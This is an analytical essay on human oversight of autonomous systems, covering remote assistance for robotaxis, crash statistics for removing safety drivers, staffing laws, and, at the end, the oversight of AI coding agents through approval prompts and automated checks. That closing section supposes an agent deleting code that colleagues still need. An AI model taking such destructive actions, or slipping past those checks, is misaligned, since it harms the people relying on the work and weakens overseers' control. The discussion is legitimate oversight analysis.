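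In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers take goods from the shelves and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and shelf sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In April 2024, The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India helped to review the purchases. It also reported that they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's internal target was 50 per 1,000. Amazon disputes this account.

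Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of shopping visits, when the software could not determine what someone had bought. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, later stated as fact that the technology had relied on workers in India to monitor customers. That is too strong, because no court or regulator has settled the question and Amazon has not published figures that would let anyone else do so.

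Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a review. A worker who checks a video before Amazon charges the customer is doing part of the cashier's job. If the worker labels the video a week later, the sale has already gone through, and the label only helps improve the software. A useful count would include only orders that could not have been completed correctly without the person. Cruise's dispute over its remote sessions was about much the same issue.

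### Why undisclosed help is different

Sims put Waymo's remote agents in the same category as the workers at Presto and Amazon. The TechSpot article originally described Waymo's cars as "switching control" to remote drivers, but TechSpot later corrected this. The correction matters because it concerns who does the main task. A Waymo agent occasionally answers a query from a car that drives itself, whereas Nate's contractors allegedly did the whole job.

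Disclosure also lets investors work out what a service costs. Suppose a worker costs $6 an hour and needs five minutes to complete an online purchase, so each purchase that a person handles costs 50 cents in labour. An investor who believes that people handle 5 per cent of purchases will expect labour to cost an average of 2.5 cents per purchase. If people handle all of them, the true cost is 20 times as high, and it will not fall as the company grows. Waymo's published staffing and mileage let anyone make a rough estimate of what its remote assistance costs.

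The public has a further interest in knowing how people are involved when a service can hurt someone. San Francisco officials knew that Waymo had remote agents, so after the blackout they could ask how many there were and what had happened to the queue. If Waymo had concealed them, the city would have been planning for vehicles that sometimes stopped for no apparent reason. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff argued that a fully driverless vehicle needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup inside. A regulator can apply that principle only if it knows whether there is a human backup in the vehicle and whether people are assisting it remotely.

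It is not dishonest to use people while the software improves. A young company may reasonably serve its first customers by hand to learn what they want. Presto got into trouble for what it told investors about its human workers, not for employing them.

Robotaxi firms describe what their remote staff do but keep the rate of assistance secret. Withholding the rate is different from misstating it, and none of the seven firms that answered Markey claimed to operate without human help. But Presto's investors needed to know how much of the work people did, and a robotaxi investor who wants to know the same thing has to rely on the firm's assurance that its software resolves most problems by itself.

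## What evidence supports removing the safety driver

A firm deciding whether to remove its first safety drivers has no record of the software driving without them. During its test miles, the drivers could intervene, and some of their interventions prevented crashes. A low crash rate may therefore be due to good software or to drivers who intervened in time.

A simple relation shows why the crash record cannot separate the two:

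crashes with a driver aboard = dangerous software errors × share the driver fails to correct

Suppose a test fleet has four crashes in a million miles. The software may have made five dangerous errors, of which the drivers corrected one, or 40, of which they corrected 36. Without drivers, the fleet would crash five times in the next million miles in the first case and 40 times in the second.

A count of interventions does not show whether a car can drive safely without a safety driver. Cautious drivers take over in many cases where the car would have coped, and a firm that trains its drivers to act early will record more interventions. The firm has to work out what would have happened each time if the driver had not taken over.

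### Replaying an intervention

Developers use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. An engineer replays the vehicle's recording up to the moment the driver took over, then lets the software continue driving. The simulator moves the vehicle as the software commands and uses a model to move other road users. If the vehicle hits something, the engineer estimates the impact speed and the likely injuries. Developers then add the simulated crashes to the real ones and divide by the miles driven to estimate the crash rate without a safety driver.

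The results of replaying a safety driver's interventions in simulation depend heavily on how the model treats other road users. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a van is pulling out of a side street. The recording shows what the van did after the test car braked, but not what it would have done otherwise. A replay that keeps the van on its recorded path may count a crash that the van's driver would have avoided, while one that assumes drivers always react within a second may miss a crash that would have happened. A firm that replayed 100 interventions might find 20 crashes under the first assumption and three under the second, so it should publish both figures.

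The simulator must also reproduce what the sensors would have detected from places the vehicle never reached. Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, which probably made its brakes look more effective than they would have been. Errors like these grow as a replay runs, so a three-second replay is more trustworthy than a 20-second one. Replaying old interventions with a new software release is a reasonable way to check whether the release fixes old mistakes, but it can miss new ones that no driver has yet had a chance to correct.

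Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the mistakes behind those deaths. But a human started every crash in the sample, so the results are no evidence about mistakes that only software would make. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian under it, which few human drivers would have done.

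### How many miles are enough

Once the drivers have left, a firm can count crashes directly, but the worst ones are rare. A fleet that has driven a long way without a death may be safe or may have been lucky. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to put a limit on the luck:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ miles driven without an event

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So if the true rate is above 3/n, the chance of at least one death in n miles is more than 95 per cent.

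If a fleet drives one million miles without a death, its fatality rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.10 per 100 million, so the fleet could be more than 270 times as deadly as ordinary traffic. It would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit down to 1.10.

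The required mileage also rises as roads become safer. At the 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, about 238 million miles were needed. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, and matching that would take 294 million.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to cover the distance required. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their figure as 275 million miles without a failure, based on a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

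"Driving to Safety", a RAND report, estimates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. It concludes that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before deployment. Waymo's fleet now drives four million miles a week and covers that distance in about 16 months, but Waymo could accumulate these driverless miles only after deciding that it no longer needed a driver. RAND's conclusion still holds for a firm making that decision for the first time.

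Milder crashes are more common, so a fleet can produce evidence about them much sooner. The first three human rates in the table are Waymo's estimates for the cities it serves.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
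| Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 273 million |

A fleet that has had an event needs more miles to demonstrate the same level of safety than a fleet that has had none. A good injury record does not guarantee a good record on deaths, since a system might fail very rarely but at high speed.

Tesla's claim of 3.1 million miles with nobody injured is not comparable to the human rate in the first row, which includes kinds of injuries that Tesla left out. The claim would be impressive if it covered the same injuries.

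### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo has published results for 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its cars' crashes with those that human drivers of passenger vehicles would have had over the same distance, based on police records from the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

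| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human rate were known exactly, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

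The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These made up almost half of Waymo's total. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the totals do not show how often its car was the one in front.

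*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among all firms that report to NHTSA with the mix among human drivers. Its results are consistent with especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The method does not use mileage, so it cannot establish how often the vehicles crash.

Waymo's researchers led the work behind these results. The latest peer-reviewed version, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. Its reviewers assessed the method but not the figures Waymo has added since. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

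The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Firms must report even trivial contact to NHTSA, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. An estimated 22 per cent of 736 reports from all firms met this standard. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury rate was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, very close to the company's own figure.

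The two comparisons differ more on individual cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reported a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a crash rate 4 per cent above the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures put the reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco at 90 per cent, the largest of any city. IIHS's city figures include minor crashes, which may account for much of the gap. Waymo's weighting may also matter, since it produces an injury-crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco more than three times that in Phoenix.

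Waymo would still show a reduction in injury crashes of about 74 per cent if it did not raise the human benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but this explains little of the reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the latest human-driven vehicles.

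The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo has made the roads safer, but sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard. Nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate in the same way.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful test. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, described a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. Even if that were the only death in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 4.7 divided by the mileage, or 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate of 1.10.

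That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles. A robotaxi firm's record includes every death in a crash involving one of its vehicles, even if another vehicle did the harm. For police-reported crashes nationally in 2022, counting crashes gives a rate of 1.9 per million miles, while counting the vehicles involved gives 3.3. On the other hand, the national rate includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's results come from urban roads that it had mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted.

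Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo was right to remove its safety drivers in these cities. The evidence does not apply to another firm's software, and Waymo obtained it only by removing the drivers.

### Remote staff are part of the record

Waymo's crash rate reflects the whole service, including its remote agents, and Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely. The results therefore support running cars with no driver and about 70 agents on duty. They do not show that half as many agents would be enough, or that the cars would cross dark traffic signals equally well without an agent's confirmation.

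Waymo's crash rates also combine many software releases. Waymo argues, reasonably, that splitting the mileage by release would leave too little for a statistical test. But combining releases means that a long record gives only indirect support to the newest software. The August 2025 release that made cars drive past school buses caused no known collisions, so the fault did not show up in the crash rate.

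The crash rate also excludes harm that involves no contact with a Waymo vehicle. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, the patient may be harmed, but Waymo's injury count does not change. If a firm cut its remote staff and its vehicles blocked more streets as a result, its crash rate could stay the same. Judging such a cut would require other measures, such as how long vehicles stay stopped in traffic lanes and how quickly emergency services can reach patients.

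### The argument before removal

The best evidence arrives too late to justify removing a firm's first safety drivers, so firms usually rely on a safety case instead. It starts with a main claim, such as that a vehicle can carry passengers in a certain district without a driver and without unreasonable risk. Engineers break this into smaller claims that they can test, such as that the vehicle stops safely if its steering fails. To support that claim, they could disable the steering on a test track at many speeds, on wet and dry surfaces. A reviewer would then look for conditions they had missed.

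A safety case makes good use of evidence from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving, none of which is sufficient alone. But it covers only the hazards its writers thought of. If nobody lists a person trapped under the vehicle after a collision, thorough evidence on all the other hazards will not help.

Waymo requires an "absence of unreasonable risk" before it releases software to drive without a human driver. It sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the surrounding operations, and assesses each new release against them. To test collision avoidance, it compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a more demanding standard than the average driver. Waymo's public summary does not give the scores a release must reach.

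Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, whose five main claims are that its trucks are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. "Fail-safe" means that a truck remains acceptably safe when something breaks. Interiano's letter includes a related requirement that a truck must stay safe without a reply from remote staff. Engineers can test this by leaving requests unanswered, which makes it more useful than a general promise of safety.

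Outsiders can examine Waymo's and Aurora's reasoning for removing the safety driver, at least in outline, but for Tesla they have mainly results. Tesla's mileage announcements, crash reports and October safety report describe what happened after the monitors left. They do not set out what the cars had to achieve before Tesla removed the monitors in January 2026. James noted in September that Tesla had not released data on disengagements either, which might have shown how the software performed under human supervision. Tesla may have had strict internal criteria, and it did begin with only a few cars.

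### Removing people too early or too late

If a firm removes safety drivers too early, its vehicles injure people whom those drivers would have protected, but if it waits too long, some people may ride with, or be hit by, human drivers when a safer robotaxi could have made the trip.

An influential 2017 RAND study, as Waymo summarises it, compared deploying automated vehicles when they were only marginally safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early deployment would prevent more harm. The reasoning is that a small benefit starts at once and grows as the software improves, whereas waiting prevents no harm until the better system is deployed.

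Automated vehicles replace human driving and record the errors that engineers need to correct, whether or not a safety driver is on board. These benefits are a good reason to put the vehicles on the road, but not necessarily to remove the safety drivers. A service with safety drivers can expand too, so the case for removal depends on how much smaller it would be than a service without them.

The example in the table uses the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. It assumes that a safety driver would prevent half of the software's crashes and that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of ordinary human driving.

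| Software alone, compared with human drivers | Injury crashes avoided per million miles, no safety driver | With a safety driver | How large the driverless service must be to avoid as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally safe | 0 | 1.9 | No size is enough |
| 10 per cent safer | 0.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 times as large |
| 82 per cent safer, like Waymo | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 times as large |

For software as good as Waymo's, keeping safety drivers does more harm than good if it shrinks the service by more than about 10 per cent. Keeping them would very probably shrink it by more than that, because a driver adds around $2 to the cost of each mile. The case for removing drivers would be stronger if they prevented fewer than half of Waymo's remaining crashes, which they might, since another vehicle causes some of those crashes.

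For software that is only slightly better than people, the answer is usually the opposite. The driverless service would have to be more than five times as large as the supervised one. A firm with a few hundred cars may also be waiting for vehicles or permits anyway, in which case safety drivers delay its growth very little. RAND's argument is therefore weakest for the marginally safer systems it was meant to defend, if the alternative is a supervised service of similar size.

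The assumption that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving is generous, because some trips replace a bus ride or would not have happened at all, and the cars also drive empty between passengers. At Waymo's injury rate this hardly matters, since the service reduces injury crashes as long as more than 18 of every 100 miles replace human driving. If the service were only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, more than 90 of every 100 miles would have to replace human driving.

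Removing safety drivers too early can also cause the delay that RAND wanted to avoid. When Cruise lost its permits, it lost any trips that its cars would have made more safely than human drivers.

A firm can limit both mistakes by removing drivers from a few cars first. Ten cars that each drive 180 miles a day would have an injury crash about once every five months if they were only as safe as human drivers. Such a small fleet limits the possible harm but produces evidence slowly. It would need almost 15 months without an injury crash to pass the 0.8-million-mile test, whereas 100 cars would need about six weeks. But 100 cars running the same software would have an injury crash roughly every two weeks, so the firm needs to decide before expanding how many crashes would make it put the drivers back.

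## What laws require of human oversight

A firm decides for itself what evidence is enough to remove its safety drivers and when to put them back, unless the law specifies this. Most laws on oversight staff specify one of six things, and the table gives an example of each.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A licensed person aboard every automated heavy commercial vehicle in Colorado | Vetoed in May 2026 |
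| Qualifications | Technical training for remote supervisors in Germany | In force |
| Location | Remote drivers of vehicles in California must work in the United States | Takes effect in July 2028 |
| Response time | Firms must answer California's emergency services within 30 seconds | In force since July 2026 |
| Vehicles per person | One remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis in China | National trial guidelines, issued in 2023 |
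| Disclosure | Quarterly records of blocked roads and response times in California | Takes effect in July 2028 |

### A person in the vehicle

Colorado's legislature voted in May 2026 to bar software from driving a heavy commercial vehicle unless someone with a commercial licence was aboard, watching and ready to intervene. The bill passed by 59 votes to 4 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate, but the governor vetoed it on 28 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, 2026).

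The licensed person would have had to sit in the driver's seat only if the truck carried hazardous materials. On other trips, they could have sat in the passenger seat, where they couldn't steer. The ban would have expired in 2031, after the state patrol had studied its effects on safety. But with a person in every truck, the patrol would have had no driverless miles in Colorado for comparison.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill in September 2023. It would have imposed a five-year ban on testing autonomous trucks without a driver, and the two chambers of the legislature had passed it by 69 votes to 4 and 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Newsom argued that existing law gave the state enough authority. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since used that authority to allow heavy driverless vehicles,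 under rules it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

California requires firms to test with a test driver aboard for a set distance before they can test without one. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft before the department adopted the rules in April, sets that distance at 50,000 miles. For heavy trucks it is 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be in other states.

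At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would average about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. Software with five times that crash rate would still have a 39 per cent chance of covering the distance without an injury crash, even if the test driver prevented none. The mileage alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the DMV also reviews the firm's safety case and its records of collisions and system failures.

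Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows two arrangements. Some vehicles will carry a "user-in-charge", who doesn't drive but must be able to take over. Others will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, even when the vehicle has not requested help. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

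City regulations in force in Shenzhen since August 2022 allow a vehicle to run without a driver aboard only if the city classes it as fully automated. Even then, it may run without a driver only on roads that the traffic police have designated.

### Who may do the work, and where

Germany's autonomous driving law, in force since July 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for each vehicle that runs without a driver. This person must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and to approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. A 2022 ordinance set the qualifications, which included a driving licence and a technical education, such as an engineering degree.

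The Waymo agent in Michigan had to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing, which requires a clear picture and knowledge of local traffic law. An engineer may understand a sensor fault better than most people, but it is less clear that a degree would have helped with this task.

California regulates training more closely than education. Under the DMV's draft rules, a firm may assign a request only to an agent it has trained and certified for that type of request. The agent must hold a valid driver's licence, but the draft doesn't specify which country must have issued it, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines appear to qualify. The DMV's adopted rules apply the same requirements to commercial services as to tests. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that some provisions took effect immediately and that the state would phase in others.

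Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow truck drivers' limits on working hours. The limits don't apply to remote assistants, including those who work 12-hour shifts at Aurora.

Newsom signed California's newest law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and its requirements start on 1 July 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California. In its opening findings, the legislature calls for anyone "providing remote input" to be in the country too, because distance may slow communication, but the binding clause covers only people who brake, steer or accelerate in real time.

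The rule will change little because Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice, which the clause doesn't cover, and the Waymo and Tesla staff who can move a vehicle already work in the United States.

### How quickly someone must respond

Since 1 July 2026, firms with driverless vehicles in California have had to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), each vehicle must also have a voice link to a remote worker, and a firm must direct its fleet away from an area within two minutes of an official's message. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice link requirement. None of these duties applies to a vehicle with a human operator aboard.

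The person who answers must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody can follow hundreds of vehicles at once, so one practical interpretation is that the person must be able to quickly look up where any vehicle is and what it is doing.

SB 1246 extends the idea from telephone calls to vehicles. From July 2028, a firm must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. No firm can guarantee this when requests arrive at random. A usable standard would require staff to answer a set share of requests within a set time, such as 98 per cent within three seconds, which is roughly what Cruise claimed.

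The law also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions that the firm identifies in its own planning. A firm that doesn't plan for a citywide traffic light failure will identify only a small number. The staffing duty lapses if a wider failure of the mobile network, such as one caused by an earthquake, cuts vehicles off.

If remote staff cannot free a vehicle, the firm must immediately dispatch a "local incident technician" who can move or tow it. An early version of the bill required technicians to arrive within ten minutes. Lawmakers relaxed this to 20 minutes in at least 90 per cent of cases, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law has no time limit and leaves the DMV to set one by July 2028, taking into account the size of the fleet and whether the firm can handle several incidents at once.

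A city can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that a city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, not when the vehicle stops. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold, and it is unclear whether a caller on hold has made a request.

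*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, described another case from August 2025, in which a vehicle was stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it.

The fines make firms pay for a little of the harm that used to fall entirely on others. If recovering a vehicle costs $300, one $10,000 fine would cost as much as 33 recoveries, so a firm has good reason to keep crews nearby. The fines give it much less reason to hire remote agents for rare surges. Even if all 64 vehicles that people had to retrieve after the blackout had drawn the maximum fine, the total would have been $640,000, while the permanent staff for the hypothetical surge of 294 requests a minute would cost about $26 million a year.

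### What firms must disclose

The California DMV's draft requires each firm, including those that withheld their staffing methods from Senator Markey, to describe how it assigns requests and how it calculates how many agents must be available at a given time. A regulator could use this description to ask whether a firm had planned for a blackout, but would still need the request rate and the waiting times to know whether the plan worked.

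SB 1246 will add quarterly records of how firms respond to crashes, immobilised vehicles, fleetwide failures and requests from officials, and of how long technicians take. The DMV must publish a summary for each firm. The records won't cover ordinary requests from vehicles to remote assistants, so outsiders may be unable to check compliance with the duty to respond immediately in the most common cases.

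California now collects less information about disengagements, which occur when a test driver or the software ends automated driving. Firms used to report all of them. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Firms now report only the cases in which a test driver takes over after a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

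The old count mixed cautious interventions with necessary ones, but the new count depends on what a firm regards as a malfunction. A firm might not report that a test driver braked for a pedestrian the software had misjudged if every component was working as designed. A better record would include every intervention that simulation shows prevented a crash.

### Proposals in Washington

Several federal bills on automated vehicles are pending, and some would require disclosure. In January 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make firms report their mileage, unplanned stops and injuries. Dividing stops by mileage would give a stoppage rate, which would be a useful check on a firm that cuts its remote staff.

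On 31 March, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he was also preparing a bill on remote assistance, with standards for location, transmission delay, qualifications and reporting. The announcement did not mention a supervision ratio. The same day, Markey (2026) asked Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, to investigate the firms' remote operations, though he accepted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may make the vehicles safer.

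NHTSA wrote to developers on 8 July about driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. According to Legal 500, the agency had found "a clear pattern" of such interference and threatened enforcement. The letter was not about who the remote assistants are or how many a firm employs. In September, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that promises work on performance standards but creates no binding duties.

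A House bill introduced in August, H.R. 10033, would require an emergency hotline staffed at all hours and direct NHTSA to write minimum standards within two years. Legal 500 thought the bill unlikely to advance in the current Congress.

Two other bills could matter more. The Self Drive Act would create federal rules for automated vehicles and limit what states and cities may regulate. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House committee advanced it 12 to 11 in February, after its Democratic co-sponsor withdrew her support. If Congress passed it, it might override California's staffing rules, depending on the final wording. *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026) describes a transport funding bill, released in May, that would set the first federal framework for autonomous trucks.

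### How many vehicles each person may cover

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in 2023 that generally call for a driver or safety officer in the vehicle. If the city government agrees, a fully automated taxi may use a remote safety officer instead, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. WeRide's reported figure of 40 vehicles per operator is far higher, but it does not show that the company broke the guidelines, because it covers WeRide's operations overall and Chinese cities grant their own permits.

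California nearly adopted a ratio too. SB 1246 at first required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, which was later changed to one for every five, according to the legislature's analysis. The state Senate passed the bill 27 to 9 (Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2026), but the version Governor Newsom signed has no ratio.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* listed the one-to-three ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates". The think tank also objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although their tasks differ greatly. The square-root rule for staffing a remote centre shows that a single ratio can be a very poor fit for different fleets.

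| Fleet | Agents needed by the square-root rule | Agents at one to three | Agents at one to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 vehicles, each needing help 3% of the time | 62 | 534 | 320 |
| 10 vehicles, each needing help 20% of the time | 5 | 4 | 2 |

A fixed ratio of one agent for every five vehicles would raise the large fleet's remote assistance cost from about 8 cents a mile to 40, assuming an agent costs $30 an hour and vehicles average 15 miles per hour. The small fleet, whose software is much worse, would comply with two agents. But its vehicles need both agents' full attention on average, so it would be short of staff whenever demand rose above that average.

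The ratio has two advantages, though. An inspector can check it by counting vehicles and people, without any data on requests. It also forces a firm to keep spare capacity. At one agent to five vehicles, the 829 Waymo vehicles on the road during the blackout would have had 166 agents, enough to handle the hypothetical surge, which would have kept 147 busy.

Whether a low ratio makes sense also depends on the job. A person with three video feeds can check each one often enough to notice a hazard, so one to three is a reasonable limit for someone who has to watch. For someone who waits for requests, response time is the better measure, as long as the regulator also checks the answers. Otherwise a firm could comply by answering quickly but wrongly, or by programming its vehicles to request help less often.

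American drone rules fall between the two. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbids a pilot to fly more than one small drone at a time, but it can waive the limit for an operator that shows it can fly several safely. Percepto, which makes inspection drones, has announced a waiver that lets one pilot operate up to 30. That number applies to a particular system and use, and the operator has to justify it. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would reduce the need for case-by-case approvals.

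A road regulator could likewise start every firm at a low ratio and raise it as the firm produced data on waiting times, wrong answers and blocked lanes. Firms now lose nothing by withholding those figures, but under this system they would have to pay for more staff if they did. The comparison is limited because an inspection drone over a fenced site can usually land when something goes wrong, while a stopped robotaxi may block an ambulance. The regulator would also need enough engineers to judge the applications.

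### Oversight without a headcount

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

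The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval rules. The European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under that system.

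Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The requirements then give false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, and blame that person when the system fails.

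Uber's test programme fits this argument closely. Engineers limited the car's emergency braking partly because a safety driver was there, and only the driver faced criminal charges after the crash. A law that required a person in every vehicle, without requiring a test of whether that person could prevent a crash, might encourage the same reasoning elsewhere.

Green's objection is weaker against remote assistance. He was writing mainly about officials who review an algorithm's recommendation, for example on whether to release a defendant before trial. A remote assistant who guides a car around a blocked lane does something the software has failed to do, and anyone can see whether the car moves. The objection is stronger when the assistant supplies a fact that the software cannot check, as in Austin.

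Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to show that the planned oversight works in practice and submit that evidence to public review before using a system. A vehicle regulator could test this by mixing recorded scenes with known answers, including stopped school buses, into agents' ordinary requests. California already requires firms to assess their agents' readiness during training, but a test during a normal shift would show how often tired or hurried agents give the wrong answer.

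## Human approval of software agents

Anthropic, an AI company, has used planted test cases to check people who approve a software agent's actions, much as a regulator could check remote assistants. A software agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Anthropic sells one for programmers, called Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), programming accounted for nearly half of the actions that customers' agents took with its models, and most of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from programming.

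### Four ways to oversee an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the agent prepares to delete old copies of the code that colleagues still need. If the agent must first ask for permission through an approval prompt, the programmer can refuse. A programmer who is watching the agent work can interrupt it. A colleague can review the result before anyone uses it, though by then the copies may be gone. A separate program can also check each action, allow the safe ones and pass selected cases to a person.

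| Form of oversight | Closest vehicle role | Main difference from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Remote assistant | Prompts cover routine actions as well as difficult ones |
| Interruption during work | Safety monitor | A command may finish before anyone has read it |
| Review afterwards | Engineer studying test logs | The reviewer can still reject the work |
| Automated check | Remote assistant | A separate program decides when to involve a person |

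A coding agent can usually wait hours for an answer without harming anyone, whereas a waiting robotaxi may block an ambulance. The agent's delays do take up the user's time, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that users could not start a large task and walk away if they had to approve every file change and command. Removing the prompts has much the same appeal as removing a truck driver who needs sleep, because the agent can keep working while the user is elsewhere. One person can also run several agents.

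Many of the mistakes agents make are easy to reverse. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can restore a file that an agent has damaged. But they cannot recall a sent email or make a published password secret again. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify each action from limited context.

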